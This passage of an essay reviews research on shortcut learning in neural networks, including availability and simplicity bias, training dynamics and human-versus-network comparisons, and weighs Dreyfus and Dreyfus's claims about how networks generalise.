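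Copies of the same network can disagree on many pictures in a test set and still share many mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and tested them on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies gave different answers for 50.9 percent of the pictures, compared with 24.5 percent for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They agreed on the other 49.1 percent, but because the copies' average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 25.9 percent, they can have agreed on the right answer for no more than about 26 percent. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer for at least 23 percent. With more than a hundred classes to choose from, two copies would rarely make the same mistake by chance.

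Random differences between runs thus affect how strongly the networks show a tendency they share, but do not explain why the networks have this tendency rather than another.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, looked for the cause in two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how well the cue forecasts the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the cue from its input. In ordinary photographs the two are hard to separate, because a background might attract a network by being reliable or just by being large. The researchers therefore made artificial data in which they could set each property independently:

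1. They gave each example a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the core cue and one for the possible shortcut.
2. They set each cue's predictivity by how often its number had the same sign as the label. This was 90 percent for the core cue and between 50 and 90 percent for the shortcut.
3. They set each cue's availability by multiplying its number by a chosen factor.
4. They spread each result over 100 input values in its own random pattern and added the two patterns together.

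Multiplying a number by 64 does not change its sign, so the cue is just as predictive as before. The effect is like coding sunshine as 3 instead of 1 in the two-weight network.

Since both cues contain some information, even a perfect learner would use the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible rule. Suppose that the shortcut is right 85 percent of the time and the core cue 90 percent. In the artificial data this means that the cues' averages are 1.04 and 1.28 times their spread. The two cues also had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so each partly repeats the other. After allowing for this, the best weights are in the proportion

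core : shortcut = (1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04) : (1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28) = 0.66 : 0.27

The core cue should therefore count about two and a half times as much as the shortcut. The researchers defined a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the best rule's reliance on it.

The networks favoured the more available cue when both were equally predictive. They also favoured a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. This bias was larger in deeper networks when researchers tested them with a shortcut that was 85 percent predictive and 64 times as available as the core cue.

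The kind of unit mattered too. A linear network only multiplies and adds, however many layers it has. Most networks also apply a nonlinear step after each layer, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Trained on the same data, linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

In the two-weight example, a change of units made a linear network sort by weather because tanks and sunshine always occurred together and more than one pair of weights fit the data equally well. In the artificial data, the cues often disagree, so one linear rule fits better than all the others. A linear network that trains for long enough can reach this rule in any units, since it can give a smaller weight to the cue with larger numbers. A nonlinear network can fit the same examples with many differently curved boundaries, so the size of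 a cue can probably matter more.

Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Linear networks have no availability bias. In ReLU networks, the cue with the larger value of

availability × (average / spread)

has more influence. If the cues are equally predictive, the more available one always wins. With the averages above, the shortcut needs to be only 1.28 / 1.04 = 1.24 times as available as the core cue to win. A shortcut that is right just 60 percent of the time has an average of about 0.25 and would need to be about five times as available. The proof depends on several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, not its size, so these thresholds are a rough guide.

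One of the approximations is that examples of the same class are nearly alike. Lim and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that linear networks can depend too much on a shortcut after all, if most training examples contain it and examples within a class vary a good deal. When they made this variation very small, the number of examples with the shortcut no longer affected the network's decision boundary. Unbalanced data can therefore make linear networks rely too much on a shortcut, even though differences in scale do not.

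The effect of size also appears in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and used their colours as the two cues. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less predictive cue. On Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. It classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately after the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. These changes made the background less available without altering how often it matched the bird.

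### Simplicity bias

A cue can also be more available because using it takes a simpler rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. The boundary needs one piece if one class has values above zero and the other has values below, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

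Their artificial examples had 50 cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. One cue needed a single cut to separate the labels, and the other 49 needed four. To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between test examples so that those cues no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others did not affect its accuracy.

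In another version, the simple cue was useless for a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it alone could score at most 95 percent, while each of the more complex cues still allowed 100 percent. Networks still relied on the simple cue, even though this lowered their accuracy. This is a stronger result than finding an ordinary shortcut, which at least does well on an in-distribution test.

Shah and colleagues then made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Every picture in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every picture in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures relied entirely on the digit. Adversarial training did not help. Neither did combining the answers of several networks, as one would expect if they all used the same cue.

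The networks relied on the digit even though both halves of each picture predicted the label perfectly. A person sorting the pictures into "A" and "B" might well have relied on the digit too, but the researchers did not test any people.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same stacked pictures and reports that networks do learn to use the photograph when researchers select the most important features differently.

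### How the easy cue gets ahead

These experiments show which cue wins but not how training leads there. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the process mathematically in a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of numbers that are either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number usually equals the label, and the rest are noise. If the third number is wrong in 10 of 100 examples, the cues compare as follows:

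| Cue | Matches the label | Does not match | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Second number | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Third number | 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Whether the first two differ | 100 | 0 | 1 |

A network has to combine the first two numbers to find the perfect cue, and neither number is useful alone. While the weights are still small, training changes each input's weight roughly in proportion to that input's correlation with the label, so the weight on the third number, the shortcut, grows from the first steps. A unit can make progress on the perfect cue only if its random starting weights happen to contrast the first two numbers slightly, and its progress is proportional to that contrast. The weights for both cues grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start.

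After that, the shortcut slows the better cue down. Once the network answers by the third number, most examples have a low loss and change the weights very little. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate the delay for a single idealised unit that has already learned the shortcut. Let *λ* be the share of examples in which the shortcut is wrong. The shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it matches its actual reliability, here 90 percent, which corresponds to an output of

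*γ* = ln((1 − *λ*) / *λ*) = ln 9 = 2.20

From then on, the strength of the better cue grows exponentially at a rate of

*R* = 2*λ*(1 − *λ*)*γ* = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 2.20 = 0.40

The better cue overtakes the shortcut when its strength reaches √*γ* = 1.48. If it starts at 0.01, it has to grow 148-fold, which takes ln 148 / 0.40 = 12.6 units of training time. With a learning rate of 0.05, that is about 250 steps. The same formulas show what happens when exceptions are rarer:

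| Examples in which the shortcut is wrong | Growth rate of the better cue | Steps until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 250 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 1,180 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 8,070 |

If examples that contradict the shortcut are a hundred times rarer, the network takes about 32 times longer to stop relying mainly on the shortcut. A developer who stopped training before then would get a network that still relied mainly on it, even though the data contained a perfect cue and some exceptions to the shortcut.

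Real networks may take longer than this. In one simulation with 100 inputs and 10 percent exceptions, the better cue was still very weak after the shortcut's growth had slowed. With more exceptions, some units picked up the better cue at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. The main theorem covers the case in which exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. In that case, a network trained for long enough to learn the better cue if there were no shortcut is almost always right on ordinary examples and almost always wrong on the exceptions.

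The third number is the easy cue only because of how the designer presented the data. If the input had included a number that recorded whether the first two differed, that number would have had a correlation of 1 with the label, and the network would have learned it faster than the shortcut. Availability therefore depends on both the cue and the learner.

The training method also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a variant called spectral gradient descent. In a two-layer linear network, the ordinary method learns patterns one after another, starting with the strongest, and a pattern half as strong takes about twice as long. The spectral method learns them all at the same speed, so it lacks this form of simplicity bias. It is not necessarily safer, because the paper also cites evidence that faster learning can increase reliance on unintended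 cues.

### How much comes from the data and how much from the learner

When every cue predicts the label perfectly, as in the data with 50 cues, the preference must come from the learner. When one cue predicts better than another, the data favour it, but a large enough difference in availability can outweigh this. The effects of the data and the learner depend on each other, so no general percentage can divide responsibility between them. If 10 percent of examples are exceptions to the easy cue, the idealised unit's initial preference for that cue lasts a few hundred steps. If only 0.1 percent are exceptions, the same preference could easily last throughout training.

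*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how networks change during training, suggests that the learner may have less influence on which cue is used than it seems. Networks learn simple statistics first, such as the average difference between two classes. But their bias might be towards patterns that occur often, and simple patterns might just be more common in nature or in the data people collect. This could explain part of what happens with ordinary photographs and text, but not the results of Shah and colleagues, because every one of their examples contained both the simple cue and the complex ones.

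The amount of data also affects which cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly:

total length = length of the rule + number of examples × extra length per example

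Only the second part grows with the data, so a longer rule becomes worthwhile once there are enough examples. Here are three possible rules for telling waterbirds from landbirds, with invented lengths in bits:

| Rule | Length of the rule | Extra length per example | Shortest description for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0.30 | fewer than 3,600 examples |
| The bird's appearance | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3,600 to 100,000 examples |
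| Appearance, plus signs of where each photograph was taken | 5,000 | 0.01 | more than 100,000 examples |

The first change comes at 3,600 examples because the second rule is 900 bits longer and saves 0.25 bits per example. The third rule predicts best on photographs from the same places and may fail anywhere else. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. The digits' colour was easy to use but unreliable, while their watermarks predicted the label well but took many examples to memorise. The networks moved from cue to cue in the order the theory predicts. More data from the same sources can therefore lead a network first to the intended cue and later away from it.

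## Flawed data or a different sense of similarity

The most direct way to find out whether shortcuts come from the examples or the learner is to give people and networks the same unfamiliar examples, but researchers have rarely done this. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) describe one such experiment from their own group. Each category of invented figures could be identified by its overall shape or by one other cue, such as a segment of a particular colour or a patch in a particular place. People relied on shape and could not learn to use some of the other cues at all, while networks strongly preferred those cues.

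### The cases side by side

The table compares this experiment with the earlier cases on the four tests that distinguish between the two readings.

| Case | People given the same examples | Both cues predict the label | New data alone | The cue elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and moons | Not tested | Fully connected network goes by position | Not tested | Fails |
| Digit above a photograph | Not tested | Networks go by the digit | Not tested | Fails when shuffled |
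| Invented figures | Go by shape | Networks go by colour or patch | Earlier training on shape does not help | Not tested |
| Invented names ("dax") | Go by shape | Models lean towards shape too | Not tested | No right answer |
| Texture | Not tested | Not tested at equal strength | Networks move towards shape | Works on ordinary photographs, fails on repainted ones |
| Backgrounds | Not tested | Not tested at equal strength | Networks move towards the object | Often fails |
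| Hospital in chest X-rays | Not tested | Not tested | The advantage disappears | Fails |
| Race in chest X-rays | Not tested | Does not apply | Accuracy falls but stays above chance | Works at other hospitals |
| Word overlap | Not tested | Not tested at equal strength | BERT drops the rule, sometimes for another | Fails |
| Telltale words | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Works on sentences GPT-4 wrote to the same instructions |
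| Faint patterns in photographs | Not tested | Mixed, depending on the attack | Networks become somewhat harder to fool | Works on similar photographs, other sources not tested |

People and machines received the same unfamiliar examples in only two of the eleven cases, with opposite results. The networks that ignored shape had learned only from pictures, while the models that went by shape had also learned from a lot of human writing. The tasks also differed, since the networks trained on many labelled figures and the models answered from one or two examples without any change to their weights. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters.

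### The argument from flawed data

Networks usually switched to different cues when researchers changed the training examples but not the architecture. Repainted photographs, counterexamples to the word-overlap rule and balanced sets of X-rays all weakened the networks' reliance on the unintended cue. If networks had a deep-seated standard of similarity, we would expect changing the examples to have less effect.

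Defenders of this reading can also explain some cases in which one unintended cue replaces another. Geirhos and colleagues recall a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions and that favoured men. Removing the applicants' names did not help, because the model inferred gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. The labels recorded biased decisions, so the model could lower its loss by using anything that revealed gender. Flawed data also explain the case of the knee X-rays and the beer, where there was no intended cue to find. A replacement cue is evidence of a different sense of similarity only if the labels are sound and the intended cue is available.

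In practice, though, someone has to know about an unintended cue before they can remove it from the data, and there are too many possible cues to check them all. Suppose that a picture has *k* cues, each of which can point to "tank" or "no tank", and that in the training pictures they always agree. The training pictures then show only two of the 2ᵏ combinations. That leaves *m* = 2ᵏ − 2 combinations for which a rule may give either answer, so 2ᵐ rules fit the examples perfectly:

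| Cues that always agree | Combinations never shown | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

The first row is the tank story with its four rules. To eliminate all but one rule using examples alone, a researcher would have to show every combination of cues, which with 20 cues means more than a million kinds of picture. Real photographs have many more cues, though most are not perfectly correlated. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data alone rarely constrain a model enough and cannot replace assumptions.

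This is a serious problem for the pure flawed-data reading. If a dataset is flawed whenever it fails to rule out an unintended cue, then all datasets are flawed, including the ones people learn from. The reading would still explain why a network *could* go wrong, but not why it relied on position when a child would have relied on shape.

### The argument from a different sense of similarity

Geirhos and colleagues write that networks that take shortcuts do learn and generalise, but fail "to generalise in the intended direction". They illustrate this with two sets of picture pairs. In the first set, people put both pictures of a pair in one category and networks do not. In the second, networks put both pictures in one category, although people see hardly anything in common between them. For example, a network trained on ordinary photographs may label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high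 certainty. It has extended the category far beyond the examples it was trained on, which is almost exactly what Dreyfus and Dreyfus meant by a different definition of "type".

The best evidence for this reading is that networks prefer some cues even when the data do not favour them. Networks relied on the digit in the stacked pictures, and elsewhere they kept to the simplest cue even when this made them less accurate. Bowers and colleagues report that in the experiment with invented figures, the researchers first trained some networks to have a shape bias. These networks still relied on the other cues when they learned the new figures, even when the researchers froze 49 of ResNet-50's 50 layers and trained only the last. Bowers and colleagues infer that different training does not fully explain this difference between people and networks.

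That inference is a little too quick. If the network learned to use colour when only its last layer could change, the frozen layers must already have been passing on information about colour. The earlier training had apparently taught the network to give shape more weight in one task without discarding other information. A few passes through a dataset are also a poor model of childhood learning. The experiment does show that the network's reliance on shape did not carry over to a new task, whereas people's did. Bowers and colleagues describe both cues as diagnostic but do not give figures for how well each predicted the category, so a difference between the cues may have contributed to the result.

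A few studies have measured similarity itself. Bowers and colleagues cite one in which people judged how alike pairs of unfamiliar objects were when seen from several angles. Networks matched those judgements less than 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another study, which used objects built from blocks, the best network reached 64 percent and a statistical model of a quite different kind reached 87. The second figure shows that people's judgements were regular enough to predict, so random answers cannot explain the network's low score.

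People and networks seem to differ partly in how they respond to the arrangement of parts. People who had learned simple line figures rarely mistook a changed version for the original when one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. They often did when two lines had moved but kept their relations to the others, although more of the picture had changed. Networks treated both kinds of changed figure as the original. According to Bowers and colleagues, they did so even after training on relations of this sort, so new data did not fix the problem here.

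Networks can also learn things that people cannot. Researchers randomly assigned about a million pictures resembling television static to 1,000 categories, and standard networks learned the assignments. Language networks have learned to make verbs agree with nouns in invented languages whose sentence structures occur in no natural language and are hard for people to process. Human learners seem to rule out in advance many patterns that networks learn.

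Other cues predict well but mean nothing to us, such as the cue to a patient's race in an X-ray and the faint patterns in photographs. It would be odd to call data flawed for containing a true regularity. But Buckner's discussion of artefacts suggests that we should want to know where such a pattern comes from before we credit the network with finding a real similarity between things.

A weakness of this reading is that it tends to treat "networks" as one kind of learner with one standard of similarity. Networks with different architectures share many mistakes when they have all trained on ImageNet. But vision transformers of the same type differed enormously in how well they recognised rearranged parts when their training differed. So a network's standard of similarity depends on the combination of its design and training, and some combinations produce a standard much closer to the human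 one than others.

### A matter of how much we share

Both sides can accept that the examples never single out one rule, so every learner, including a person, needs an inductive bias. The dispute is then about how much of our inductive bias, and which parts of it, a learner must share to group things as we do.

A small calculation shows why data and bias are hard to separate. Suppose that one learner starts out thinking it a thousand times more likely that "cow" refers to the background than to the animal, and another starts with the opposite odds. A picture of a cow on grass fits both ideas equally well, so neither learner changes its odds, even after a million such pictures. Now suppose that each cow on a beach counts two to one in favour of the animal. After 20 of these, the evidence has shifted by a factor of 2²⁰, or about 1,050,000, and the first learner favours the animal by

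1,050,000 / 1,000 = 1,050 to 1

The two learners now agree about cows, although they began a million-fold apart. They will still disagree about every other category where they have seen no exceptions. On this picture, the flawed-data reading applies where the examples separate the cues, and the different-similarity reading applies where they do not.

Real networks do not reliably follow this arithmetic, because they may memorise the exceptions one by one, as the network trained on Waterbirds apparently did.

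Stated so generally, the third position is almost impossible to refute. It becomes useful only when someone names a particular bias and tests its effect. Bowers and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave networks three limits modelled on the nervous system: noisy units, a narrow bottleneck like the optic nerve, and responses that could not grow without bound. The networks then learned real pictures much more easily than random static, as people do, but were no better than before at recognising degraded pictures, which people are good at. Each human trait may therefore need its own cause, and that cause does not have to be a brain-like design. Training on pictures that imitated a child's eyesight was enough to give a standard ResNet-50 a strong shape bias.

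Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to a principle from linguistics, that speakers tend to save effort. People increasingly say "plane" instead of "airplane", for example. But the easier form is not always shorter, because ease depends on the speech organs and the language someone already speaks. Similarly, how easy a cue is depends on the learner and its history.

### Rats, a horse and students

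Animals also take shortcuts. The rats that seemed to see colours were smelling the paint. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse had been reacting to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

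Students can also rely on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues imagine Alice, who loves history and tries to understand Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who has learned the chapter by rote. When the exam asks whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants, Bob gets the better grade. Educational researchers call Bob's approach surface learning. It helps in multiple-choice exams but usually fails when students have to write essays, so its success depends on the type of exam, much as the success of a network's shortcut depends on an in-distribution test.

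Animals may ignore a good cue because they already have another. After learning that a flash of light predicts food, they sometimes fail to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well. Psychologists call this blocking. It resembles the way an easy cue slows a network's learning of a better one.

These comparisons make it harder to argue that a shortcut is evidence of an alien way of thinking. Bob has the same kind of brain as Alice, and the difference between them comes from how they studied and what the exam rewarded. The rats fit the flawed-data reading less well. Their experiment was flawed, but they relied on the smell of the paint because rats find smell easier to use than colour, whereas a person in the same maze would have used the colour.

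Such cases made animal researchers more cautious. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do, a rule now known as Morgan's Canon. Geirhos and colleagues propose that machine learning researchers likewise should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. One way to apply this rule is to test a model that cannot have the ability, such as one that sees only half of each sentence pair. If that model does well, a high score on the test is weak evidence of the ability.

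The canon is a rule for when to doubt a success. It doesn't cover failures, which can also mislead us. A person who recognises a cow in a blurred photograph by its surroundings would also fail a strict application of the canon.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers usually forget this distinction when they compare people with machines. Infants know something about gravity, since they stare longer when psychologists show them an object that seems to float, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. Fair tests can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees cannot produce English sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky,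 sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, and choosing tasks that suit each. Experiments that gave machines a model of the retina and people a fixed list of labels are examples of the first two. For the third, Firestone describes a study in which people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch was made slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and the researchers concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the patches to suit people. When other researchers chose patches to suit a network, its accuracy fell just as sharply.

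Firestone accepts that people and networks still needed different patches, but considers this a lesser difference, like a child's preference for stickers over money. That is reasonable if the question is whether the two systems process pictures in the same way. For the Dreyfuses' question, this difference is the more important one, because by a learner's definition of "type" they meant which features it finds telling. Firestone's treatment of texture bias has the same limit. Networks classified by shape once their training required it, which shows that they had the competence all along but doesn't explain why they need to be made to use it.

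Firestone thought one difference survived fair testing. Nine convolutional networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but did barely better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. The researchers attributed this to a basic limit of networks without feedback connections. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report that feedback may not be necessary for such tasks, and warn that researchers' human point of view can bias how they interpret results.

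Bowers and colleagues reply that the networks that had learned to judge sameness had been tested only on pictures much like their training pictures. In a harder test with new kinds of shape, networks failed on some kinds even after training on all the others, whereas people can judge all of them without practice. These results date from 2022 or earlier, and small networks have since learned to match rotated shapes almost without error.

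A fair comparison also depends on an accurate picture of human performance. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. In some comparisons, children sat on a familiar person's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger from behind a plastic screen, and researchers took the children's better results as a sign of superior minds. Buckner thinks critics of deep learning make similar mistakes. They point out, for instance, that the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000. Buckner answers that people learn from many more examples than we usually assume.

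Much of the evidence about shortcuts is open to this criticism, since most of the studies never tested any people. But some researchers did test people, who recognised shuffled photographs, broken outlines and cats with elephant skin better than the networks they were compared with.

Buckner also sees a danger in Firestone's distinction. Because researchers can define a competence in different ways, a disagreement about values may look like one about facts. The network that relies on the forest lacks the competence if it is defined as recognising a bird by its body, but has it if it is defined as naming birds correctly where they usually live. Experiments can show what follows from each definition, but they can't decide which is right.

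Bowers and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that researchers are too easily impressed when networks resemble us. A digital clock perfectly predicts the positions of a mechanical clock's hands but works on entirely different principles. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, averaged over many pictures. Bowers's group trained a network to classify photographs by a small patch of pixels added to each one. When the patches were in suitable places, the network's internal responses matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as those of a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Conversely, Firestone notes that a small child would probably get a low behavioural score on this benchmark despite having a human brain.

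A match or mismatch between networks and people is therefore weak evidence until someone changes one cue at a time. Firestone and Bowers agree on this but expect different results. Firestone thinks many apparent differences will disappear, while Bowers and colleagues hold that current networks explain almost none of what psychologists have discovered about vision. Other researchers take positions in between. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) rejects both extremes, and *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes changing the data and learning methods. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) warns against assuming that more capable systems will automatically be more like us.

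### Judging the four claims

Dreyfus and Dreyfus's first claim was that a network that gives unexpected answers may have been using a different definition of "type" all along. The claim holds up well where researchers could state the other definition and predict new answers from it, as they could with the position of the stars, the hospital in the X-rays and the word-overlap rule. Nobody can put the definition into words for the faint patterns, but another network can learn it and apply it to new pictures, which supports the claim almost as well. The claim fits less well where a network has memorised exceptions or changes its answer because of a fault that no other network shares, since calling such mistakes a "definition" adds nothing.

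Their second claim, that a network must share a whole list of features with the human brain, from its size to its socialization, is too strong. Transformers have neither the brain's wiring nor its early development, yet some of them recognise rearranged parts and broken outlines nearly as well as people do. No network has been shown to generalise as people do in every respect, so the strictest form of the claim has not been refuted, but mainly because it sets such a demanding standard. Little evidence suggests that every item on the list is necessary, and copying some of the brain's architecture has not reliably helped.

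Socialization is the most interesting item, and the brothers seem to have meant something richer by it than training data. Elsewhere in the article they write of social behaviour that people acquire by imitation and training, which is not a matter of labelled pictures. If they had meant only training data, their claim would be much easier to defend, because networks do come closer to our groupings when they learn from captions, from varied text or from pictures like those an infant sees. But it would add little to the flawed-data reading, that a network needs the right examples. Language models complicate this, because they have not been socialized themselves but have learned from text that is largely a record of people explaining, correcting and persuading one another.

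The hundred copies of BERT confirmed a modest form of the third claim, that the training examples do not determine how a network will treat new cases. The brothers were wrong to go further and suppose that no two networks generalise similarly, because the copies all tended to use the same shortcut.

The fourth claim, that learners should acquire concepts first and experience later, has the least support. Programs became superhuman at chess without any lessons. The brothers also expected a shared early education to make learners agree later, but the hundred copies of BERT began from identical pretrained weights and still diverged on unusual sentences. The evidence still supports the idea that the order of learning matters, as it did for the networks that saw blurred pictures first, although nobody had taught those networks any concepts.

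### Philosophers on Dreyfus and neural networks

Philosophers who return to Dreyfus often single out the problem of similarity, which Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* with the example of apples. Someone who has eaten apples only indoors has to decide whether they are also edible outdoors, and in principle anything a person knows might bear on the answer. Brey infers that a network able to generalise like a person would need a body like ours, a human upbringing and millions of processors instead of hundreds. He considered the problem unsolved at the time and the field too young to judge.

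Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, agrees that a network's designer does the abstracting by deciding which new cases count as similar. Sharkey compares this to law, where a judge who applies a rule must first see that the present case is relevantly like the original one. The comparison suits networks trained on hand-picked labels better than it suits language models, whose designers do not specify most of the similarities the models learn. Sharkey's main complaint is that Dreyfus was too sympathetic to neural networks, because they reduce intelligence to electrical events and leave out consciousness. None of the four tests bears on this complaint, which is separate from the question of how networks group things.

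According to Sharkey, Dreyfus later argued that a machine would need a model of our bodies and needs, as well as our brains, for things to matter to it as they do to us. Language models have no body, but they can do a good deal that Dreyfus thought required one, such as working out from context what a short text implies about someone.

The Dreyfuses' 1992 pessimism about general artificial intelligence now looks mistaken. In 2001, Brey could still write that networks recognised faces but had been unable to handle mathematics or logic. By 2021, Buckner cited networks that had beaten masters of Go and StarCraft II, and others that wrote essays people often could not tell from human ones. Today's commercial models are general-purpose and work on mathematics, medicine and everyday text. Wang and Song tested three such models in October 2026 and found that none let a celebrity's name override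 what a text stated.
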